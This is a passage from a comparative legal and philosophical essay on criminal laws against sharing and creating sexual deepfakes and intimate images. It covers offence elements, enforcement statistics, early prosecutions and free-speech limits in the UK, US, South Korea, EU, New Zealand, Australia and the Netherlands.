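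The same document shows that, over the same five years, 23% of defendants in cases of basic harassment, which requires no purpose of causing harm, left the magistrates' court without a conviction or a Crown Court trial. That is more than twice the share for section 33. The two offences differ in many ways, and prosecutors charge only where they expect to win, so this does not show that motive was easy to prove. It does show that any cases the requirement blocked were dropped before charge, by officers and prosecutors who thought they would lose.

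The Commission also collected earlier data from 34 police forces, which recorded at least 28,201 reports of the section 33 offence between April 2015 and December 2021, with a charge in 6.2% of them. Charge rates were low under the old law from the start, and Refuge's figure for its first year was similar, at 5.8%. The Commission expected its new base offence to bring more prosecutions, and estimated that these, with the resulting prison places and legal spending, would cost about £2.3 million a year.

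There are few official figures for convictions since the change. The CPS says in *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024* that it does not collect them centrally, so its staff went through individual files for one police area.

| West Yorkshire cases | Convictions | Custodial sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 6 |
| 2022 | 11 | 11 |
| 2023 | 15 | 12 |
| January to June 2024 | 12 | 7 |

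Twelve convictions in six months may not be as large an increase as it appears. The CPS had already destroyed a further 27 files under its retention policy, and if most of those were older cases, the figures for earlier years are too low. Many of the 2024 convictions probably also began as section 33 charges. The table is more useful on sentencing. About three-quarters of the people convicted went into custody, which suggests that the cases reaching court were serious.

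The one other official series counts deprivation orders, which take away property such as the phone used in an offence. Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that courts made 17 of these orders in intimate image cases in the first nine months of 2024, up from 3 in the whole of 2023. The rise could mean more convictions, or only that judges had started using the power more often.

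### How few of these cases are known to involve fakes

Almost nothing in these figures is specific to synthetic media. Refuge's definition includes deepfakes, but police record an image offence the same way whether the picture is real or not. A Home Office minister confirmed in January 2026 that the government holds no central figure for how many of these offences involve deepfakes.

When asked about cases since June 2025, Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched its crime descriptions for terms such as "deepfakes", "fake" and "AI Generated", and found two crimes. It was recording several hundred intimate image offences a year at the time.

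The count of two is almost certainly too low. The search covered the crime code for threats and for sharing with intent to distress or for gratification, but not the separate code for the base offence, where a fake shared as a joke, as in case A, belongs. The search would also miss a report in which the officer wrote "edited photo" or did not realise that the picture was fake. Many victims may never learn that a fake exists. But even if the true number were ten times higher, fakes would be a small part of the caseload, and the before-and-after figures would still mostly reflect cases involving real photographs.

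Even a reliable count of fakes would not isolate the effect of dropping the intent requirement, because section 66B made that change on the same day it brought fakes within the law. Refuge's figures are still some guide to the obstacles a deepfake victim will meet at the police station, since officers have to trace the person who posted the image and examine a phone whether the image is real or fake.

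### South Korea's change in 2024

South Korean lawmakers removed a different kind of motive requirement. Until 2024, making a sexual deepfake of someone was an offence only if the maker had the "purpose of distribution". Prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to pass the fake on, but not that the maker wanted to hurt anyone. Lawmakers deleted those words and, in the same reform, made it an offence to possess, buy, save or watch such material. According to Bailie, the maximum sentence is now seven years for making a sexual deepfake and three years for the new offences. Bailie ranks the law among the most comprehensive anywhere.

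The change matters most for the man in case B. He kept the fake of his colleague to himself, which would have been his best defence under the old wording but is no defence under the new wording to a charge of making it. In case A, the student who posted the classmate's picture in a group chat could have been guilty before the reform, since posting it is good evidence of a purpose of distribution. The friends who saved the picture, or perhaps only looked at it, may now be guilty too.

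South Korea is a poor place to measure the effect of a lower threshold because its reform changed the offence of making sexual deepfakes and created new offences for their audience at the same time. A rise in the number of suspects could come from either change. Police had also begun a national crackdown on sexual deepfakes in August 2024, weeks before the new law took effect, after a public outcry over fakes of students and other young women in Telegram chat rooms. A crackdown finds more offenders under any law, and publicity brings more victims forward, which would raise the number of cases even if police did nothing differently.

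A large share of any increase in arrests would therefore probably have happened without the legal change. Someone who posts fakes to a Telegram channel plainly means to distribute them, so police who could identify that person could already make an arrest under the old wording. Removing the purpose-of-distribution requirement matters only for makers who had shared nothing and left no sign that they planned to. To measure the effect of the change, Korean prosecutors would have to count only the convictions of such makers.

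## Proof of harm

South Korea's old rule depended on what the maker planned to do with a fake, whereas in many other countries the offence depends on what the fake did, or might have done, to the person in it. Some laws require prosecutors to prove that the fake caused harm, others that the accused intended or risked harm, and others that harm was likely. Consent-based offences require none of these, because the legislature has presumed that sharing such an image without consent is harmful.

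| Version | Statute | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | Italy, article 612-quater of the penal code (2025) | "causes unjust harm to a person" (translated) |
| Harm intended or risked | Ireland, section 2 of the Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 | "with intent to cause harm", or "being reckless" about it |
| Harm likely | EU Directive 2024/1385, Article 5 | "likely to cause serious harm" |
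| Harm presumed | New Zealand, section 22A of the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, added in 2022 | "knowing that the victim has not consented", or being reckless about it |

### What the statutes mean by harm

American federal law combines two of these versions. Under U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which also makes platforms remove reported images, prosecutors in a case about a fake of an adult must prove that:

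- the accused knowingly used an online service to publish a digital forgery, meaning a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one;
- the person depicted did not consent to the publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern; and
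- the publication "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm".

The maximum sentence is two years. On harm, prosecutors can choose whichever alternative is easier to prove.

The Act does not define harm or set a minimum degree of it. Under its wording, a week of ordinary embarrassment might be enough, as might the fee a woman pays a lawyer to get the picture removed. The Act also does not specify what the accused must have known about the harm. Read literally, it makes a man guilty if he posts a fake and the woman in it is harmed, even if he did not wish to hurt her. American courts usually presume that a mental element applies to each fact that makes conduct criminal, so his lawyer could argue that he must at least have known of the risk.

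The U.S. Congress wrote a separate offence for fakes of people under 18, with no harm element. Prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor", or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years.

New Zealand's original offence, section 22 of the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, is the hardest of these to prove. The accused must have posted "with the intention that it cause harm to a victim". The post must be one that would harm "an ordinary reasonable person in the position of the victim", and it must have harmed the victim. The Act defines harm as "serious emotional distress". Section 22A, added in 2022, removed these requirements for intimate images. Prosecutors now need to show only that the accused posted the image without reasonable excuse, and either knew that the victim had not consented or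 was reckless about whether they had. Section 22A does not mention fakes, and it is uncertain whether a generated picture is an "intimate visual recording" of anyone. A member's bill that came before Parliament in 2025 was meant to settle this.

Ireland's Act covers fakes more clearly, since its definition of an intimate image includes what "purports to be" the person's body. It has two offences. The section 2 offence carries up to seven years in prison and requires intent to cause harm or recklessness about it, but not actual harm. The section 3 offence carries up to 12 months and requires no such intent or recklessness, but the sharing must have seriously interfered with the person's "peace and privacy" or caused "alarm or distress".

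Italy's offence covers more than sexual images. It applies to anyone who causes a person unjust harm by sharing, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that have been falsified or altered with AI and could be mistaken for genuine. The sentence is one to five years. Prosecutors can usually proceed only if the victim files a formal complaint.

The EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws by June 2027, and prosecutors must bring charges under those laws rather than the directive itself. The national laws may be wider than the directive's minimum. According to the preamble, courts can infer the likelihood of serious harm from objective facts, taking the circumstances of the case into account. A judge could therefore find that a fake was likely to cause serious harm without hearing the victim describe any.

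### The victim as a witness

When the law requires actual harm, the victim usually has to describe it in court. She might say that she stopped sleeping or left a job, and the defence can ask for her medical records, suggest that she was already depressed, or blame another event. If the law requires intent to harm, the best evidence is on the accused's phone, and she may only need to confirm that the picture is of her and that she never agreed to it. If the law requires only that harm was likely, the court mainly considers the picture and its audience. Under a consent-based offence, she testifies only about consent.

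According to Refuge's figures for England and Wales, many victims already withdraw from cases under laws that do not require proof that they suffered. A rule that makes a victim's distress part of the case gives her another reason to withdraw.

Some victims never learn that a fake of them exists. Section 22 in New Zealand would not apply in these cases, because a woman cannot be distressed by an image she has never heard of. The Take It Down Act might, because the fake could still harm her reputation and perhaps her income, for example if an employer sees it and drops her from a shortlist. But investigators would hardly discover that without contacting her, and their call would upset her. A defence lawyer could then argue that the police caused her distress. That argument is weak, since she would be distressed by the publication they told her about, but the harm requirement is still awkward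 to apply when a site holds fakes of thousands of women who may not know. Under the Irish section 2 offence and the EU's "likely" wording, it does not matter whether the victim ever finds out.

A victim may also find out and not be hurt. Suppose a woman laughs at the fake, tells her friends and goes back to work. If the statute requires actual harm, the man who posted it has committed no crime against her, though he would have if he had picked a more anxious colleague. Defenders of the harm element can reply that criminal liability often depends on luck, and that breaking someone's nose is a worse offence than a punch that leaves no mark. But the punch that leaves no mark is still an offence, whereas the Take It Down Act has no lesser offence to cover a woman who copes well. The man is liable under the Act only if he meant to hurt her or she lost money or reputation.

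The EU wording only partly solves this problem, because the conduct must be likely to cause serious harm "to that person". A lawyer could argue that a particular woman was known to be thick-skinned and so unlikely to be seriously harmed. New Zealand's "ordinary reasonable person" wording would defeat that argument on only one of the three points that section 22 requires.

Causation can be harder to prove when the victim is famous. An actress may already be the subject of thousands of fakes, and prosecutors must show that the ones the accused posted caused her further harm. If she is a politician, the defence may also argue that the image is a matter of public concern, although it is hard to see what a realistic sexual fake adds to any public debate. She may also want to avoid a trial that would draw more attention to the pictures. But fame makes some kinds of harm easier to prove, such as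 when an advertiser cancels a contract.

### Case A under each statute

Case A is the student who posted a classmate's fake nude in a group chat as a joke.

| Offence | Could the student be guilty? |
|---|---|
| United States, adult classmate | Yes, if the post harms her and a group chat counts as publishing |
| United States, classmate under 18 | Only with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or a sexual purpose |
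| EU directive, Article 5 | Doubtful if the fake shows only nudity |
| New Zealand, section 22 | No, because the student did not intend harm |
| New Zealand, section 22A | Yes, if a fake counts as an intimate visual recording |
| Ireland, section 2 | Only if the student realised that she might be harmed |
| Ireland, section 3 | Yes, if she is distressed or the post seriously interferes with her peace and privacy |
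| Italy | Yes, if the fake looks genuine, it harms her and the student knowingly accepted that risk |

In the United States, the student's guilt may depend on whether a friend in the chat shows the classmate the picture. If nobody does, prosecutors would need evidence that others in the chat thought less of her. They would also have to persuade the court that the student had published the fake. The Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) warns that sending an image to one person by email or direct message might not count. A federal court once treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing activity, but in a case about a different section of the same statute. A chat with thirty members falls between a message to one person and a public post, and courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

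Oddly, the rules can make a case harder to prove when the victim is a minor. If a student passes round a fake nude of an 18-year-old classmate, her suffering is enough to satisfy the harm element, even if the student never intended it. If she is 17 and suffers just as much, prosecutors must prove a purpose such as humiliating her. They could reasonably argue that sharing the picture for laughs is an attempt to humiliate her, but they would not have to prove this if she were an adult. Federal child pornography law may apply if the picture is explicit enough.

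Article 5 of the directive covers real images of a person's "intimate parts" or of sexual activity, but it covers manipulated images only if they make it appear that the person is "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Many nudification tools only remove clothes, so a country that copied the directive's minimum wording might not cover the images these tools most commonly produce. Article 5 also requires the sharer to make the image accessible to the public, although the preamble describes this as potentially reaching a number of people, which could include a group chat.

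### James Strahler

Federal prosecutors had charged three people under the Act as of July 2026, according to a count by Beck, a reporter for the court-news site Court Watch. One of them, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under it.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with threats and with real and AI-generated nudes. He made a video that appeared to show one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also generated sexual images of boys from his community. Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026.

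Beck lists four counts in the indictment: one of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse material. Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that in September a court sentenced the defendant to 15 years in prison. The forgery count has a two-year maximum, so at least 13 of those years must be for the other counts. That count also covers only a small part of what he did, since the Act became law on 19 May 2025 and the FBI arrested him the following month.

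Because Strahler pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to prove harm to a jury, but they would have had little trouble doing so. Sending a fake of a woman and her father to her colleagues is strong evidence of a wish to hurt her. Beck also describes how Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend to a woman he was secretly tormenting. He texted her, "My heart hurts seeing this happen to you," so he could not have claimed to be unaware of her distress.

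The Strahler case reveals little about the harm element of the Take It Down Act. Federal cyberstalking law already requires intent to harass, injure or intimidate, and conduct that causes, attempts to cause or could be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors who could prove that against Strahler could also prove harm under the Act.

### The Brooklyn arrests

The other two defendants are a better test, because neither seems to have contacted the women in his fakes. Federal agents arrested Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, on 19 May 2026, and prosecutors in Brooklyn charged them separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* sets out the allegations:

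| | Shannon | Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| Albums published since May 2025 | At least 360 | About 113 |
| Women depicted | About 90 | About 50 |
| Views | Millions | Nearly a million |

Shannon's alleged victims include politicians, actresses and musicians. Hernandez allegedly also posted fakes of private women, some of them acquaintances. According to Beck, one of his albums contained sexual content made from graduation pictures in a high-school yearbook, and his accounts advertised the material as showing real people he knew.

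Both men are presumed innocent, and neither had been convicted as of the July count. If their cases go to trial, prosecutors will have to decide how to prove harm. A man who uploads celebrity fakes to an adult site may want views, money or sexual gratification without intending to harm the women depicted. Prosecutors could argue that he was practically certain some of them would suffer, but American law does not always treat that as intent. Proving actual harm is probably safer, but prosecutors would need the women's cooperation.

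Officials have so far described the harm in general terms. The US attorney, Joseph Nocella, said the images "degraded and violated victims", and the announcement describes no injury to any particular woman. The complaint against Hernandez is narrower than the headline figures. FindLaw reports that it singles out nine victims and 57 images and videos, and mentions hundreds more that were left out of the arrest warrant. Prosecutors may have picked the nine because agents had identified them and could interview them, though nobody has said so publicly.

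How much harm prosecutors must prove may depend on the number of charges. The Justice Department says each man faces up to two years, the maximum for a single offence, while FindLaw counts two years for every image or video. With one charge, prosecutors may need to prove harm to only one woman. Charging all 57 items separately would allow a much longer sentence but require evidence of harm, or intent to harm, for each woman depicted.

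Evidence of harm should be easier to find for the private women than for the celebrities in Shannon's albums. A recent graduate whose neighbours come across the album can describe what happened next, and few people will have seen other fakes of her. The defence can ask why Shannon's albums hurt the celebrities when so many others were already online.

### The CFAKE seizure

The government has explained its view of harm to famous victims in one other place, an affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026). In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge in New Jersey allowed Homeland Security Investigations to seize the web addresses of CFAKE, a site that published sexual fakes of female celebrities. Users had apparently uploaded material under more than a thousand screen names. The people depicted included heads of state, first ladies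 and royalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

An agent interviewed one of the women, whom the affidavit calls Victim-1. She said the images were forgeries and that she had not consented to their creation or publication. The agent concluded that publishing them "is intended to cause harm and has caused harm", including psychological harm. The affidavit does not report anything Victim-1 said about how the images affected her. The affidavit was enough for a seizure, which requires only probable cause, but a jury would expect to hear more about the harm.

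The agent used looser wording for the site's owners, alleging that they had invited uploads in circumstances that "very predictably caused" harm to the victims. The Act does not use the word "predictably", which the agent may have added in case a court decides that the accused must have foreseen the harm. The best evidence of foresight was in the site's terms, which invited any celebrity "upset at your representation here" to get in touch and asked why she felt worse off than all the others. The agent cited this invitation only to show that the owners had not sought consent, but it also suggests that they expected some women to be hurt.

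To explain why the government may seize the site's addresses, the agent writes in the affidavit that they were used to publish digital forgeries without the consent of the people depicted. This passage describes a consent-based offence and does not mention harm. It is only a summary in a longer document, but it suggests that an investigator might naturally think of such a site in terms of consent, because the lack of consent is obvious and the injury to each woman is not.

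### Whether the harm element has decided a case

By July 2026, none of the three prosecutions that Beck counted had been decided on the question of harm. Strahler pleaded guilty, and the two Brooklyn defendants had been charged but not tried. A magistrate judge accepted the CFAKE affidavit without hearing from the other side. So nobody yet knows how much proof of harm a jury will require, or whether the accused must have foreseen the harm.

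Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), a widely shared summary of Beck's report, said that the Justice Department had successfully prosecuted all three cases and that the cases themselves raised serious questions. But Beck reported one conviction and two pending cases, and did not question whether the charges were justified. Beck thought the Act useful against prolific offenders and persistent harassers, but was unsure that it would do much about isolated fakes by former boyfriends, classmates or colleagues, a kind of case nobody had brought.

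The harm element could be one reason for that. A former boyfriend who posts a single fake may leave no threats or messages, and the woman it depicts may be the only source of evidence that it hurt her. But federal prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose large cases under any law, and three defendants are too few to tell these explanations apart.

In New Zealand, *Police v B* was decided on harm alone, though it involved real photographs. A man posted revealing pictures of his estranged wife on Facebook, and the police charged him under section 22. She gave evidence of her distress, but the trial judge dismissed the charge because he did not think it amounted to "serious emotional distress". In 2017 the High Court allowed the police's appeal. It held that the judge should have considered her evidence as a whole instead of weighing each reaction separately, and that the court should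 look at how intense the distress was, how long it lasted and how it showed.

A woman described her distress in court, and a judge found it insufficient, before the prosecution eventually got the ruling it wanted. Under section 22A, which Parliament added five years later, prosecutors would not have needed her evidence of distress.

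## Making or requesting a fake that is never shared

The man in case B keeps his sexual fake of a colleague to himself, and she does not know it exists. Offences that require sharing or harm cannot apply to him. Several legislatures have still made it a crime to create such a picture, although philosophers disagree about whether he has wronged her at all.

### Sections 66E and 66F

England and Wales have had such an offence since 6 February 2026, when part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. It added section 66E to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Prosecutors must prove that:

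- the accused intentionally created a purported intimate image of another person;
- that person did not consent to its creation; and
- the accused did not reasonably believe that the person consented.

A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of a person in an intimate state but is wholly or partly fake. The person must appear to be an adult, because the law on indecent images of children covers images of people who appear to be children. Brightening or cropping a real nude is not an offence under section 66E, since the section excludes edits that add neither intimate content nor a new person.

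The section doesn't require any particular motive or any harm, and it applies even if nobody else saw the picture. The man in case B is therefore guilty unless he had good reason to think that his colleague agreed. If the classmate in case A is an adult, the student commits this offence before posting anything.

An accused person can also avoid conviction by proving they had a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define "reasonable excuse", but wanting the picture for one's own sexual use almost certainly does not count, because that would excuse the typical offender. Ministers must review how the defence works and report to Parliament by February 2028.

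Only magistrates can try the offence, and the maximum sentence is six months, as it is for the base sharing offence. The court can also take away the image and the device that holds it. Prosecutors have longer to bring a charge than they do for the base sharing offence. They must charge within six months of the day a prosecutor receives enough evidence, and no more than three years after the accused made the image. If the man in case B made his fake in March 2026 and police found it in January 2028, prosecutors could still charge him.

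Section 66F covers asking someone else to make the fake. Suppose a man posts a colleague's holiday photograph on a forum and asks whether anybody can digitally undress her. He commits the offence by posting, even if nobody replies or every member of the forum lives abroad. Asking for a particular detail, such as a pose, is also an offence. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* points out that a person can make a request without words, by accepting an offer or meeting its conditions.

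The section describes requests to a "person or persons", so typing a prompt into an app is probably not a request. If the app produces the picture, the user has created it and section 66E applies. If the app refuses, the user has probably committed neither offence, because English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have no equivalent yet. According to Bailie, both governments have consulted on one, and Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add it to a bill already before the Assembly.

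### The Netherlands, Australia and Florida

The man in case B would probably be guilty in every place below, but prosecutors would have to prove different things about consent depending on the place.

| Place | Banned conduct | Mental element on consent | Is it an offence to keep a fake that someone else made? | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating, requesting | No reasonable belief in consent | No | Six months |
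| Netherlands | Making, possessing | Maker: acted "intentionally and unlawfully" (translated). Possessor: knew or should have suspected how the image was made | Yes | One year |
| Victoria | Producing | None stated, but production must breach community standards | Not under this offence | Three years |
| New South Wales | Altering, creating | Knew that there was no consent, or was reckless about it | Not under this offence | Three years |
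| Florida | Generating, soliciting | None stated | Only with intent to "maliciously promote" it | Five years |

Staatsblad's *Wet seksuele misdrijven* (2024) defines the Dutch offence as making a sexual image "of a person" (translated) and does not mention fakes. In a written answer published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Beckerman en Van Nispen* (2025), the justice minister confirmed that the offence covers deepfakes. The Netherlands is the only one of the five that punishes a friend who merely keeps a copy, although South Korea goes further and punishes watching. Florida's narrower possession rule may reflect American constitutional protection for some private possession of sexual material.

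Victoria's offence, as set out in AustLII's *Producing intimate image*, includes an example close to case B, in which someone digitally puts another person's face on a naked body from an online magazine. The community-standards test exempts much of the conduct that the reasonable excuse defence covers in England. For instance, a doctor who photographs an unconscious patient during an operation might not breach those standards. An accused who honestly misjudged the standards has no defence.

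New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025*, in force since 16 February 2026, requires prosecutors to prove more about the defendant's state of mind than English law does. A man who sincerely believed, because he misread a joke, that a colleague had agreed to a fake could be guilty in England but not in New South Wales. The maximum sentence in New South Wales is also six times as long. The Act covers generated sexual audio as well, and only the Director of Public Prosecutions can approve a charge against someone under 16.

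Florida has the longest sentence and one of the lowest thresholds. Under the Florida Senate's *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026), even offering to make a fake counts as generating one, and labelling the picture as fake is no defence. If the intent requirement Foley found in Florida's law on real nudes still stands, a Floridian who makes a fake for himself is easier to convict than one who publishes a real photograph.

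### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman argued in 2020 that it is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with a fake like the one in case B. He called the problem the pervert's dilemma, a name that Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, thought unfortunate. It consists of three claims that look plausible separately but cannot all be true:

1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong, even if the maker keeps it private.
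2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is not normally wrong.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the private fake and the private fantasy.

The third claim is the best one to challenge. The argument for it is that the fake and the fantasy both start from how the colleague looks in public, both place her in a sexual scene that never happened, and neither is seen by anyone else or changes her life. Some philosophers instead reject the first claim and hold that a private fake is worrying but not wrong in itself. Rejecting the second is less attractive, since people have only limited control over what they fantasise about.

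Öhman's own solution was to consider the wider practice, not just the single act. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Öhman argued that consuming sexual deepfakes "plays a role in the social degradation of women". On this view, a man who makes one joins a harmful practice, unlike a man who fantasises.

This view identifies a wrong to women in general, but the colleague seems to have a complaint of her own. It also implies that a woman who made a fake of a male colleague would have done little wrong. And men's private fantasies may be just as gendered as their fakes, in which case the view does not distinguish the two.

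### Her likeness, her choice and the risk of a leak

A second objection to the third claim is that people have a right to control their likeness. Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that our image and voice are so closely tied to our identity that we have a moral right against others manipulating hyper-realistic digital versions of them. *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (Benn 2025) gives a more detailed argument, which does not depend on anyone seeing the fake.

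Benn starts with a hidden camera that films a couple having sex in a holiday flat. The sex was consensual, but the filming was wrong because consent to an act is not consent to an image of it. Making a sexual image of someone therefore needs separate consent.

Benn next argues that a fake is an image "of" the person. A picture can be linked to a person because they are recognisable in it or because it derives physically from a photograph of them, and editing need not break either link. Victorian studios removed wrinkles from portraits, and phone filters now alter a picture before the user takes it, so there is no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored one. Adding a sexual scene to an ordinary photograph turns it into pornography. A sexual fake is therefore pornography of the person and needs their consent.

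Benn also argues that two familiar objections fail. A fake does not invade the colleague's privacy, because it reveals nothing about her real private life, and it need not defame her, because there is nothing depraved about ordinary sex.

Anyone who accepts Öhman's third claim can reply that the hidden camera is wrong because it records something that really happened, so the need for consent does not carry over to a picture of something that did not happen. Benn answers that fictions can wrong people, but offers little to persuade a reader who thinks that the recording matters. The physical link also extends very far, because an image generator learns from photographs of huge numbers of people. Benn accepts that if the link never breaks, all of them might be entitled to object to any pornography the generator produces, but leaves open where it breaks.

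Other replies appeal to sexual autonomy, the idea that people should decide for themselves what part they play in sexual life. If this covers being imagined, then fantasies are wrong too, but if it covers only what a person actually does, the fake doesn't violate it, because the colleague did nothing. These replies therefore need autonomy to cover sexual images but not sexual thoughts, a distinction Benn's argument was meant to explain.

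The simplest difference is that a file can leak. Someone can steal the man's laptop, his partner can open the folder, or he can send the picture to a friend when he is in a bad mood. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on someone for a trivial benefit, even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. A lawmaker can accept this argument without settling any of the philosophical questions.

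But the risk comes more from keeping the picture than from making it. A man who makes a fake of a colleague on an offline computer and deletes it after a minute has put her in almost no danger. Each stored file may also matter less now that anyone who wants to humiliate her can generate a new fake.

### Drawings, stories, lookalikes and the dead

A good reply to Öhman should also give sensible results in similar cases, such as when the man draws his colleague nude from memory, writes a sexual story about her, films a consenting performer who looks just like her, or makes a fake of a colleague who has died.

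| | Practice as a whole | Control over likeness | Sexual autonomy | Risk of a leak | Is it an offence under section 66E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Weak | Unclear | Applies if it covers fakes | Smaller, since nobody would think it was a photograph | No |
| Written story | Weak | Does not apply | Applies if it covers fakes | Smaller | No |
| Lookalike | Weak | Unclear | Doubtful | Strong, since viewers may think it is her | Possibly |
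| Fake of a dead person | Applies | Depends on whether the dead can be wronged | Doubtful | Falls on the family | Doubtful |

Few people would want to prosecute someone for a sketch or story they keep private. An autonomy argument broad enough to cover an unshared fake seems to cover these too, which is a reason to doubt the argument. De Ruiter's right covers only hyper-realistic images, and section 66E covers only images that look like a photograph or film, so both exclude the sketch and the story. It is less clear whether Benn's argument excludes the sketch, which is recognisable but not made from a photograph.

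Benn discusses a case similar to the lookalike case, in which one identical twin appears in pornography and the other objects. People may think they are watching the objecting twin, but nobody filmed her, and Benn thinks both points have force. The English offence may unintentionally cover the lookalike, because its definition does not mention AI or software, and a film of the performer "appears to be" a film of the colleague but is not one. A court might well read the words more narrowly. The New South Wales offence does not raise this problem because it requires an altered or digitally generated image.

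Benn argues that nobody can consent to pornography on another person's behalf. If that is right, no relative could approve a sexual fake of someone who has died, though people have long disagreed about whether the dead can be wronged at all. Section 66E requires "another person" who does not consent, and a court would probably take that to mean a living person.

Together, the likeness and leak arguments explain fairly well why the English offence covers realistic pictures of real people but not sketches or thoughts. Neither argument is conclusive alone, but the law often punishes conduct because it is risky and slightly disrespectful, and asking for consent is a small burden on the maker.

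### Finding a picture that nobody has seen

The colleague in case B cannot report a picture she doesn't know exists. Police will mostly find it when they search the man's devices for another reason, such as a harassment complaint. Critics can therefore argue that the offence will add charges to existing cases but do little to deter a man whom nobody suspects. The law firm DLA Piper similarly called enforcement the real test of the English offences in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026).

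Dutch experience gives some support to this. The Netherlands banned making such images years before England did. In 2025 a group of Dutch victim-support and privacy organisations concluded that the country had enough laws against online sexual abuse. The justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that the organisations instead wanted better supervision and faster removal of images.

Supporters reply that the offence lets police act before a picture spreads. If the man's girlfriend finds the folder and rings the police, they can seize the laptop under section 66E, and a court can order that he never gets it back. Without an offence of making, they could do nothing until he shared the pictures. Requests may be easier to find than private files, since police can read public forums. The offence also helps when a fake has already spread and the evidence shows who made it but not who posted it.

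There are no published figures on how often these laws are enforced before the maker shares anything. Enforcement depends on somebody finding the picture or the request first. It can also distress the colleague, because police will usually have to ask her whether she consented, and she then learns about a picture that might otherwise never have troubled her. Many women would still want to know, particularly if the man works beside them.

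### Convictions so far

Australia's first federal deepfake prosecution involved fakes that were shared. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, altered a teenager's graduation photograph and distributed the results through several accounts on X. The victim told the court that she first saw the graduation photograph on a pornographic website. Yeates pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using an online service to harass or offend.

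The man was sentenced to two years and three months, but Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that he avoided immediate imprisonment under a release order. The federal offence punishes transmission, so it would not apply to the man in case B. Bailie explains that creating the material only raises the maximum sentence from six years to seven.

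A Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer (2022) that a court in The Hague had convicted someone of making a sexual deepfake in March 2021, under an earlier version of the current offence. But *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes* (Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans, 2023) describes a later case, over a fake of the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma, as the first such prosecution in the Netherlands. The disagreement suggests that even specialists struggle to keep track of these cases.

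There seem to be no widely reported convictions under section 66E or 66F in England and Wales. The offences are ten months old, and magistrates' courts hear many cases that no journalist attends. Prosecutors have until February 2029 to bring a charge over a fake made on the day the law came into force.

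## Free-speech limits on lower thresholds

A man charged under section 66E cannot ask an English court to strike down an Act of Parliament, but an American defendant can argue that a statute violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If the judge agrees, the prosecution ends however clear the evidence is. American legislators who want to drop an intent requirement therefore need to know whether courts would uphold the law without it.

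Under strict scrutiny, one of two tests judges use, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The law fails if a less restrictive law would work as well.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government's interest need only be substantial and unrelated to suppressing speech. The law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

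Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. A defendant can also argue that a law is overbroad, meaning that it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the conduct it may properly punish. Defendants can make this argument even if the state could punish their own conduct.

### Vermont and Illinois

In October 2015 a Vermont woman sent nude photographs of herself to Anthony Coon over Facebook Messenger. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as Coon's girlfriend, found them in his account, posted them publicly and tagged the woman. According to the state supreme court's opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (Justia), VanBuren called the woman a "moraless pig", threatened to ruin her and asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson".

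Vermont's statute required prosecutors to prove that the accused intended to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person depicted, and knew that the person had not consented. The disclosure also had to be one that would cause a reasonable person to suffer harm. The trial judge still struck the statute down because the state had not shown that civil penalties would be inadequate.

The state supreme court applied strict scrutiny and reversed that decision. It found a compelling interest in preventing severe harm to victims, and noted that hardly anyone objects to laws that bar doctors or banks from disclosing people's records. It considered the statute narrow enough because of its precise definitions, its exceptions for matters of public concern, and its intent and harm requirements. In a footnote, however, the court declined to say whether the intent requirement was essential.

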